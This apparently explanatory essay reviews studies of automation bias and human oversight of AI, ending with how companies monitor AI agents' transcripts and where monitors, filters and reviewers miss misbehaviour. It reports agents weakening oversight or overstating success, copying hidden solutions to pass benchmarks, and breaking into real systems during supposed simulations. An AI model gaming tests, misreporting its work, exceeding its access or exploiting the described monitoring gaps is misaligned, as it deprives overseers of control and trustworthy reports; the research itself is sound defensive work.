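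Training in AI doesn't prevent people from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment.

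About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because only half of the recommendations contained errors, the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice the average drop. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### Less effort beside a better machine

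Economists point out that checking less may be a sensible response to a good machine, even though automation bias can look like a failure of attention. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes and catches 70% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong on 20% of cases, a reviewer finds an error about every 36 minutes of checking. If it is wrong on 2%, finding one takes about six hours. A reviewer who has other work, or who earns the same either way, has little reason to keep checking carefully.

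A team could become less accurate when its AI improves. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from 44 applications, and gave them AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and made worse judgements than those with the weaker AI. The recruiters' own contribution apparently fell by more than the better AI added.

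A larger experiment found the same loss of effort but little harm from it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true and could search the web. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%, but this made their own information only slightly less accurate. People do seem to work less when an AI is confident, but how much accuracy they lose varies from task to task.

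### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also make mistakes when they combine the AI's opinion with their own. They may count shared evidence twice, for instance when the same reassuring comment in harmful code has persuaded both the AI monitor and the reviewer. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Agarwal, Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz had earlier studied how seeing an AI's predictions affects radiologists' judgement. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), this was because the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two.

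Giving the AI too little weight makes radiologists change their minds too rarely, and double-counting the evidence they share with the AI makes them too sure when it agrees. Telling them to trust the AI more could therefore reduce the first mistake but make the second worse. The economists concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few should go to a radiologist with AI help.

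### Good advice that people ignore

People sometimes ignore good AI advice as well as follow bad advice, although warnings about automation bias can give the impression that they generally trust AI too much. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found both mistakes among skin doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, and ignoring good advice reduced accuracy more. The 46 doctors answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The table divides their 736 decisions into the four boxes used earlier, with some numbers calculated from the reported ones.

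| Before the doctor saw the AI's answer | Decisions | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | **736** | **608** |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers, but the AI alone was right on 644 of the questions, or 87.5%. In 17 cases, doctors gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. In 61 cases, they stayed wrong although the AI had shown them the right answer. They accepted right advice and resisted wrong advice at about the same rate, 64%. Ignoring right advice caused more errors only because doctors had many more chances to do it.

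The same doctors could trust the AI too much when its sources seemed convincing. They accepted 77% of its useful corrections when they thought at least one source supported its answer, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But when the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. The study didn't vary the sources at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of this.

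All of these doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may copy it more often and ignore it less often. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 50 doctors, also found that people gained little from a strong AI. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. Distrust may not be the only reason the doctors gained so little from GPT-4, since the researchers wrote the prompts when it worked alone, while the doctors had to work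 out how to use it themselves. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI help improved doctors' scores, though the doctors with AI still showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

In the fact-checking experiment, people ignored good advice mainly because they overrated their own information. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's advice about the right weight but relied too heavily on their own impressions. The radiology study had instead attributed people's neglect of good advice to a lack of confidence in the AI. In training, a reviewer who already trusts the AI enough may therefore learn more from seeing their own past mistakes than from seeing the AI's successes.

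### When to show the AI's answer

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out what these reactions mean for the design of a team. Let x be the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing that estimate. If x is accurate, the AI alone will be right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". The AI should therefore decide alone whenever

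V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people in the experiment did worse than if they had simply followed it. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. When its estimate was 50%, the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time.

The researchers then tested several designs on new participants. The table includes their figure for the AI deciding everything.

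| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything and don't see the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without seeing its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest after seeing its estimate | 74.9% |

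Showing people the AI's estimate on every statement improved their accuracy, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Both designs that let the AI decide the cases it was confident about did better than the AI alone. Showing people the estimate on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI is unsure about those cases, so its estimate gives people little information.

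If confident AI answers lead people to put in less effort, a team might make the answers vaguer to keep them working. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version that reduced the AI's estimates to three levels. People were right 72.5% of the time, about the same as with precise estimates. Vaguer answers might help more on tasks where effort drops more sharply, as it seems to have dropped among the recruiters Dell'Acqua studied.

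This is good evidence for choosing between people and AI on simple factual questions, instead of having people review every AI answer. It is weaker evidence for harder oversight tasks, because the participants were laypeople who saw only a number. An AI that supplied evidence or pointed to a flaw might help them more. The design also misses mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, as any confidence threshold does.

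### How copying removes independence

Copying makes two reviewers' mistakes more alike, even when it makes the second reviewer more accurate.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much people copy an AI's labels when they review them. They recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main test, five people labelled each quote. When they worked without seeing GPT-4's labels, a majority of the five agreed with 40% of them. When other groups saw the labels as suggestions, a majority agreed with between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Reviewing the suggestions didn't save time.

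Unanimous agreement also became more common. All five people chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without seeing them, but 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Agreement among five people is normally strong evidence that a label is right, but much of this agreement came from all five having seen the same GPT-4 labels.

Copying can also make the AI look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from people working alone, its average F1 score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, the score was 0.79, although GPT-4's labels were the same. Many of the themes were open to interpretation, so some of the changed labels may have been improvements. But a developer who scores the AI against labels its suggestions influenced is partly comparing the AI with itself.

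A team catches fewer bad outputs when the person copies the AI's verdict. In the earlier example, the AI misses 50 of 1,000 bad outputs, and a person who misses 30% independently of the AI would catch 35 of those 50. Suppose this person now sees the AI's verdict first, adopts it without checking in 80% of cases, and checks the rest as carefully as before. If the 80% rate also holds for the 50 outputs the AI missed, the person would check 10 of them and catch 7.

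| | Person checks every case | Person copies 80% of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs the person catches | 700 | 900 |
| AI misses the person exposes | 35 | 7 |
| Error correlation with the AI | 0 | 0.58 |

The person's miss rate falls from 30% to 10%, so a test of their accuracy would show a large improvement. But they now catch only a fifth as many of the bad outputs the AI misses. If they copied all of the AI's verdicts, they would catch 950 bad outputs but none of those the AI misses, so the team would in effect have one reviewer.

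Error correlations measured on people working alone, such as the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found, may be much too low for reviewers who see the AI's verdict first. To find out what these reviewers add, a team has to show them bad outputs along with the AI's mistaken approval and count how many they still reject.

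## Forms of AI help that preserve a person's own corrections

An AI can help a reviewer without giving its verdict. It can pass on the web pages it found, suggest several possible answers, hand over part of the task, or list possible flaws. Some of these leave people much better able to correct the AI than others do, but overall accuracy doesn't show which ones.

### Accuracy where the AI is wrong

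The most useful measure is how often people are right on the cases the AI gets wrong, reported separately from the cases it gets right. Shi and colleagues split their results this way. In one of their tests, Gemini divided each case into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows the votes of three raters, and the middle row is calculated from the reported figures.

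| | Without help | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all cases | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Right where Gemini alone was right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Right where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Gemini alone was wrong on about 37 cases in 100. People corrected 13 of these without help but only 8 with it, so the score of a perfect router would fall from about 77% to 71%. Reporting only the first row would hide this loss and make the help look like a success.

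People could have got nearly the same result by copying Gemini's verdict on a random half of the cases. They would then have been right on about 89% of the cases Gemini got right and 18% of those it got wrong. This comparison is rough because it treats the vote of three people as one reviewer. But help that does no better than random copying isn't helping people judge when the AI is wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

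Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions in a second round of their fact-checking study, with a separate group of about 72 people in each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the short quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence score. The results below cover the 280 low-confidence sentences routed to people. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

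| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The quotations made people more accurate when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but lowered people's accuracy by about 16 points on sentences the AI got wrong. Verdicts with a confidence score also lowered accuracy on those sentences. A verdict alone seemed to lower it less, and that drop could be due to chance.

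Quotations can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong. The AI may have found the right page but misread it, and someone who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly. But Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, so their results don't show what happens when the quotations mislead. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues often gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

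It probably also matters whether people see the verdict before the evidence. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then checked them online. They were more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong.

Two other forms of help in the fact-checking study had little effect, whether the AI was right or wrong: a list of search results without selected quotations, and a debate in which people saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. People may have ignored this material. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides.

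The gain from quotations is less certain than it appears in the table. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group. Even if none of them had any effect, at least one would show a difference as clear as the one for quotations about one time in five. A caption in the paper also gives the unaided score as 69.3%, which would make the gain smaller, but only 67.3% fits the separate scores for sentences the AI got right and wrong.

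Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people working without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, a difference that was only just significant. Even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than people who were offered it and worked alone.

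### Practised raters gain less

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations, and took the majority vote for each sentence. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining them with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set of 1,918. Accuracy was 89.3% when unaided people judged the 280 instead, and 87.7% for the AI alone.

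Some of this improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Individual raters with quotations were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, while raters with more practice scored 74.1% without any help in a third round. Better raters may also have been more likely to come back.

In the third round, quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, reduced individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when these raters decided the 280 by majority vote.

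| What the raters saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Full output with verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

An AI developer's regular reviewers are probably more like the third-round raters than the newcomers. A form of help that worked in a trial with new reviewers therefore needs another test a few months later. If it no longer helps, dropping it would save time, since every form of help in the second round slowed people down.

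### Verdicts that people can check quickly

Showing a verdict may do less harm when people can check it quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on debt collection cases in Los Angeles where the person sued never responds. Before ruling for the company that sued, the court has to check that the company's documents meet several legal requirements. Each case has about 55 pages of documents, and court staff spend about four minutes reviewing it.

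The researchers built an assistant that extracts relevant quotations and tables from the documents, confirms that they appear there, and only then writes a verdict on each requirement. The reviewer sees the verdict next to the quotation and can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

In a randomised trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. Students who had an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took 26% less time per requirement. The AI alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students with the AI were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of them, but the differences between these two were too small to rule out chance.

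Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, although they tended to catch slightly fewer than unaided students did on the same cases. They did much better than the fact-checkers did when shown verdicts. Many of the legal checks involved finding one fact, such as the date of the last payment, so a student could confirm the AI's answer much faster than they could have found it themselves.

A person can check some of an AI monitor's verdicts without reading the whole record. If the monitor reports that an agent emailed a file to an outsider, it can point to the step where this happened. But no quotation can show that a long record contains no sabotage, so a person checking whether the monitor missed an attack would still need to read the record.

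### Several candidate answers

Offering several answers is meant to make people compare them instead of accepting the first. Xu and colleagues showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

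Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing up to three candidates from Sonnet in random order and hiding Sonnet's confidence in each. People still corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. Their accuracy on the cases it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The earlier study by Xu and colleagues may have found a different result partly because it used only questions that people mostly got wrong anyway, which left fewer corrections to lose.

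Sometimes Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list. In these cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user preferred. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time.

The explanations may have made the wrong candidates more persuasive. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about their own gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's main candidate called the reply truthful, and another candidate pointed out the earlier assumption. Two of the three raters who saw both candidates chose "not deceptive".

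Reading arguments for both sides worked better in the other study in *Confirmation bias*, in which 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before they could chat with it. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. Along with the weak result for debate in the fact-checking study, this suggests that two-sided arguments can reduce over-reliance without making people better judges overall.

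### Subtasks for the person

Dividing up a task is meant to direct people's effort to the parts where the AI is unsure. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average. People answered the roughly one-fifth of subtasks where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science. These figures come from very few questions; only about 15 of the science questions were in the low-confidence set. On the long stories, people had to answer only 0.5% of the subtasks, so most of the improvement there probably came from the AI answering smaller questions rather than from human input.

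Subtasks made no difference on the three deception datasets because the model wrote them about the topic of the conversation rather than about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. For a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced subtasks about gardening, so a person could answer every one correctly without checking for deception.

Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall question. But the model usually left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions people had no blanks to complete. They were mostly reviewing the AI's answers, which subtasks are meant to avoid.

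This can mislead people. In one case, raters had to choose which of two replies a user preferred. Gemini completed a series of subtasks, the last of which was to judge which reply was better overall, and its answers favoured the second. All three assisted raters chose the second reply, although the user had preferred the first. Three unaided raters had all chosen correctly in 80 seconds or less, while one assisted rater took nearly six minutes.

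Shi and colleagues can't be sure that the candidates and subtasks caused the loss of corrections, because they collected the assisted and unaided answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that people were assigned to these at random. On the factual and cultural questions, the models that helped people couldn't search the web, while the standalone models could. This may explain why accuracy with candidate answers fell by 26 points on the factual questions. But people with help also did worse at spotting unsafe instructions for household robots, which the lack of search can't explain. They refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe instructions without help, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with candidates.

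Routing made these forms of help even less useful. The router that Shi and colleagues used already chose the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of cases, so the team gained little when people became more accurate on cases the AI got right. Some of the losses remained on cases the AI got wrong, where the routed result was 7.2 points worse with candidate answers than with unaided people. With subtasks it was 1.7 points worse, which could be chance.

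### Written critiques

A critique points out possible problems and leaves the reviewer to decide whether they are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that would score well.

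CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers, who took about 50 minutes per review. But it also invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than they did. The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include both a real bug and a false one. To control this balance, the researchers generated many possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

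predicted quality + λ · number of passages criticised

A higher λ produces longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for human raters. It probably depends on how quickly a rater can dismiss a false alarm and how much damage a missed bug would do.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but included fewer invented bugs. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered its output, which can remove false alarms but can't recover bugs it missed. McAleese and colleagues don't report separately how many of the bugs CriticGPT missed were found by people with and without its help, which is the measure that matters most here.

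CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the critique revealed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters checked supposedly flawless answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Critiques probably helped people notice real problems, but the comparison exaggerates how much, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged.

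Later work on critiques has mostly left the question of missed errors open. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for finding faults in AI-written explanations, and its users found more problematic examples than people with a simpler tool. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range may mean the critique drew the four towards the same view, but the trial covered only one paper and the two sets of ratings came from different people.

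Critiques can also help without a human reader. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a model that solved 72% of a set of competition mathematics problems solved 75% after reading critiques from a model that solved 40%. A developer should therefore compare having a human read the critiques with having an AI read them and revise its own answer. The AI option is likely to be cheaper.

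### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Another way to protect a person's judgement is to ask for it before showing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first: delaying the AI's advice, and showing it only when people asked for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately.

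People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. A company that introduced one might therefore annoy its reviewers and give the least help to those who need it most.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still give up correct answers, as dermatologists sometimes did in the study by Chanda and colleagues. All of the dermatologists answered first, so the study can't show whether they would have given up more correct answers if they had seen the advice first. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this method in AI oversight, especially on cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

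Its main advantage may be that the team can keep the first answer. The skin doctors' first answers would have corrected the AI in 48 decisions, but their final answers did so in only 31. A team that stores both answers can send the original disagreements to another reviewer and still catch an AI error after the first person has changed their mind.

However, the person has to do a full check before seeing any help, so this method gives up time savings like those the law students had. It makes most sense where a missed error would have serious consequences, or on a sample of cases that the team uses to measure how often people can correct the AI.

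### Testing help on known AI errors

Showing people search results and quotations without a verdict is the safest choice, on current evidence, for cases the AI gets wrong. It didn't make people less accurate on those cases, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy either. Verdicts with quotations look promising where people can check them quickly. Candidate answers and partly completed subtasks need a randomised test before anyone relies on them to preserve human corrections, and critiques need a test that counts the errors the critic misses.

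Such a test doesn't have to be very large if the team already has a collection of AI mistakes. Suppose unaided reviewers are right on 60% of them, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% with AI help. It would need about 170 judgements with help and 170 without. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, finding 170 mistakes by random sampling would take about 3,400 cases, so reusing known mistakes is much less work. The team should mix them with many cases that the AI gets right, because reviewers who notice that the AI is usually wrong will trust it less than they would in their normal work.

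## Where to place people in the monitoring of AI agents

People can correct an AI monitor only on the transcripts they read. AI companies' agents now produce so many transcripts that people read only a tiny fraction of them, so how a company chooses that fraction may matter as much as the readers' skill.

### The usual pipeline

AI companies use their own agents to write code, run experiments and test new models. Each agent leaves a transcript of its actions and often its reasoning. Usually, an AI monitor reads the transcripts and flags any that look harmful, other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people read what remains. Most of this happens after the agent has acted, although some monitors can block individual actions in advance.

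*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what companies have disclosed about the scale of this monitoring. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, which is about one flag in 2,000 and at most about one transcript in a million. OpenAI's disclosures imply that it escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding transcripts for review. The companies may not be counting the same things, so these figures don't show which oversees its agents better.

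Companies are also monitoring more of what their agents do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things to measure in public, including the oversight of agents, and the company plans to let outside evaluators track the results. Wider monitoring closes gaps but produces more flags. Unless the company hires more people to read those flags, its AI filters have to discard a larger share of them.

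A single incident can produce more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had used. METR's small team spent about $400,000 on having AI analyse the material.

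### What people can catch behind a monitor

Suppose agents produce a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The monitor flags 90 of the bad ones and 1,000 harmless ones. A reviewer reads all 1,090 flagged transcripts, confirms 80% of the bad ones and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
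| Monitor, then reviewer | 72 | 50 | 59% |

As in the earlier example where both reviewers had to flag an action, the person removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses 18 bad transcripts that the monitor caught. The person never sees the 10 bad transcripts that the monitor missed. A company that wants fewer false alarms should have people review the monitor's flags, but it shouldn't count this review as a second check on what the monitor misses.

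At the scale of the large companies, people can't read every flag, so an AI filter chooses which ones they see. Suppose the filter passes on 200 of the 1,090 flags, including 80 of the 90 correct ones, and the reviewer confirms 64 of those 80, or 80%. Of the 100 bad transcripts, the monitor has missed 10, the filter has discarded 10 and the reviewer has failed to confirm 16.

The 10 bad transcripts that the filter dismissed are much easier to find than the 10 that the monitor missed. The filter's 10 are among 890 dismissed flags, or about one in 90, while the monitor's 10 are among nearly a million unflagged transcripts, or about one in 100,000. A person who reads 100 dismissed flags can expect to find about one bad transcript, but would almost certainly find none in 100 unflagged transcripts.

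A random sample of dismissed flags is a good first use of any spare reading time. At Anthropic, a filter dismisses about 99,950 flags a week without a person reading them. If one in 1,000 of those were real, that would be about 100 real cases a week, twice the number of transcripts that people now read. The true rate may be much lower, but reading a regular sample would help to show whether the filter is discarding real cases.

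### Sampling transcripts that the monitor passed

Reading random unflagged transcripts is a slow way to find the monitor's misses when misses are rare. In the example, a random sample of 5,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about 0.05 bad ones on average, so about 19 in 20 such samples would contain none. Reading one sample would take more than 400 hours at five minutes per transcript.

Finding no bad transcripts in the sample wouldn't prove much either. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n cases contains no bad ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 5,000 transcripts that is 0.06%, or about 600 bad transcripts in a million. After 400 hours of review, the team still couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed 10 or 500.

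Random samples are far more useful for misbehaviour that happens often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. At the 1.9% rate, 5,000 random sessions would include about 95 severe cases of weakened oversight. But in sessions from the research organisation Transluce, where Zhang works, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. A team therefore can't rely on another organisation's rate to decide how many transcripts to read. It could first read a few hundred random ones, which would show whether such behaviour is common among its own agents.

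For rare misbehaviour, it makes more sense to choose transcripts by how much damage the agent could have done. A team can work this out from the agent's permissions, without relying on the monitor's assessment of the transcript. For example, the team could read more transcripts from agents that can start large training runs or change how the company monitors other agents.

Suppose that 20,000 of the million transcripts come from agents with such permissions, and that these include 5 of the monitor's 10 misses. A random 5,000 of them would contain 1.25 bad transcripts on average, 25 times as many as a random 5,000 of all unflagged transcripts. If bad transcripts are no more common among the high-stakes ones, the team would again expect to find only 0.05, though anything it found would be more serious. Even when reading high-stakes transcripts, people may not recognise the bad ones, since those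 that the monitor misses may be hard for people too.

A second search can find what the first one missed if it works differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company first used AI agents to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The agents overlooked one set, which contained a fourth incident. The company found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

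Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review in the second. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first stage looked for a simple trace that any such incident should leave, not for suspicious behaviour. People could contribute a good deal by deciding which traces to search for, even if they read very few of the transcripts.

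### Showing people unusual behaviour

A monitor may also miss a kind of misbehaviour because nobody has told it to look for it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding test in which some agents looked up the official solution in the project's history instead of solving the problem. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these actions, it described it as "a routine investigation step". It recognised the exploit only after they gave it a report describing it.

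Hodoscope, the tool they built, doesn't decide what is bad. It shows people what one group of agents does unusually often compared with others:

1. It splits each transcript into single actions, such as running a command.
2. A language model summarises each action without the details of the particular task, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get similar summaries.
3. The tool places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together.
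4. At each point on the map, it compares how common that kind of action is in one group with how common it is on average in the other groups. Red areas mark actions that are unusually common in the group.

The comparison in the last step is a subtraction:

difference = density in this group − average density in the other groups

A person then clicks on points in the red areas and decides whether the behaviour is a problem. Many differences are harmless, since two models may just tend to work in different ways.

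Zhong and colleagues used this tool to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite code that the test's designers removed. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

The researchers also measured how many actions a person would have to read to reach the first clear case of misbehaviour. They compared Hodoscope's suggested order with a random order on three sets of transcripts.

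| Set of transcripts | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with one model's transcripts as the target | 3 | 29 |

These are large reductions, but the misbehaviour was fairly common in all three sets, and a person reading the actions in random order would still have found it within 100. In the monitoring example, only 10 unflagged transcripts in a million are bad, and if each is bad in a different way, they won't form a visible cluster. The tool also needs a comparison group that behaves differently, because a trick that every model used equally often wouldn't stand out. The researchers counted only actions from the group they knew to be misbehaving, but someone searching for an unknown problem might have to look through several groups first.

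Hodoscope is therefore better suited to finding new kinds of misbehaviour than to finding single incidents. That could still be a very good use of people's time, because the AI monitor can check every later transcript for a newly discovered behaviour. A single discovery may improve the checking of millions of transcripts, rather than just the one a person deals with when dismissing a false alarm. When Zhong and colleagues added examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of AI judges, the weaker judges' AUROC on ImpossibleBench rose by up to 0.065.

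### People who check an agent's work directly

The person who gave an agent its task is often the only human who looks at the result. This person doesn't depend on a monitor's flags and knows what the agent was supposed to do, which should make mistakes easier to notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice them.

In their experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

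People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Most of the failures didn't happen because people accepted the code unchecked. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
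| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

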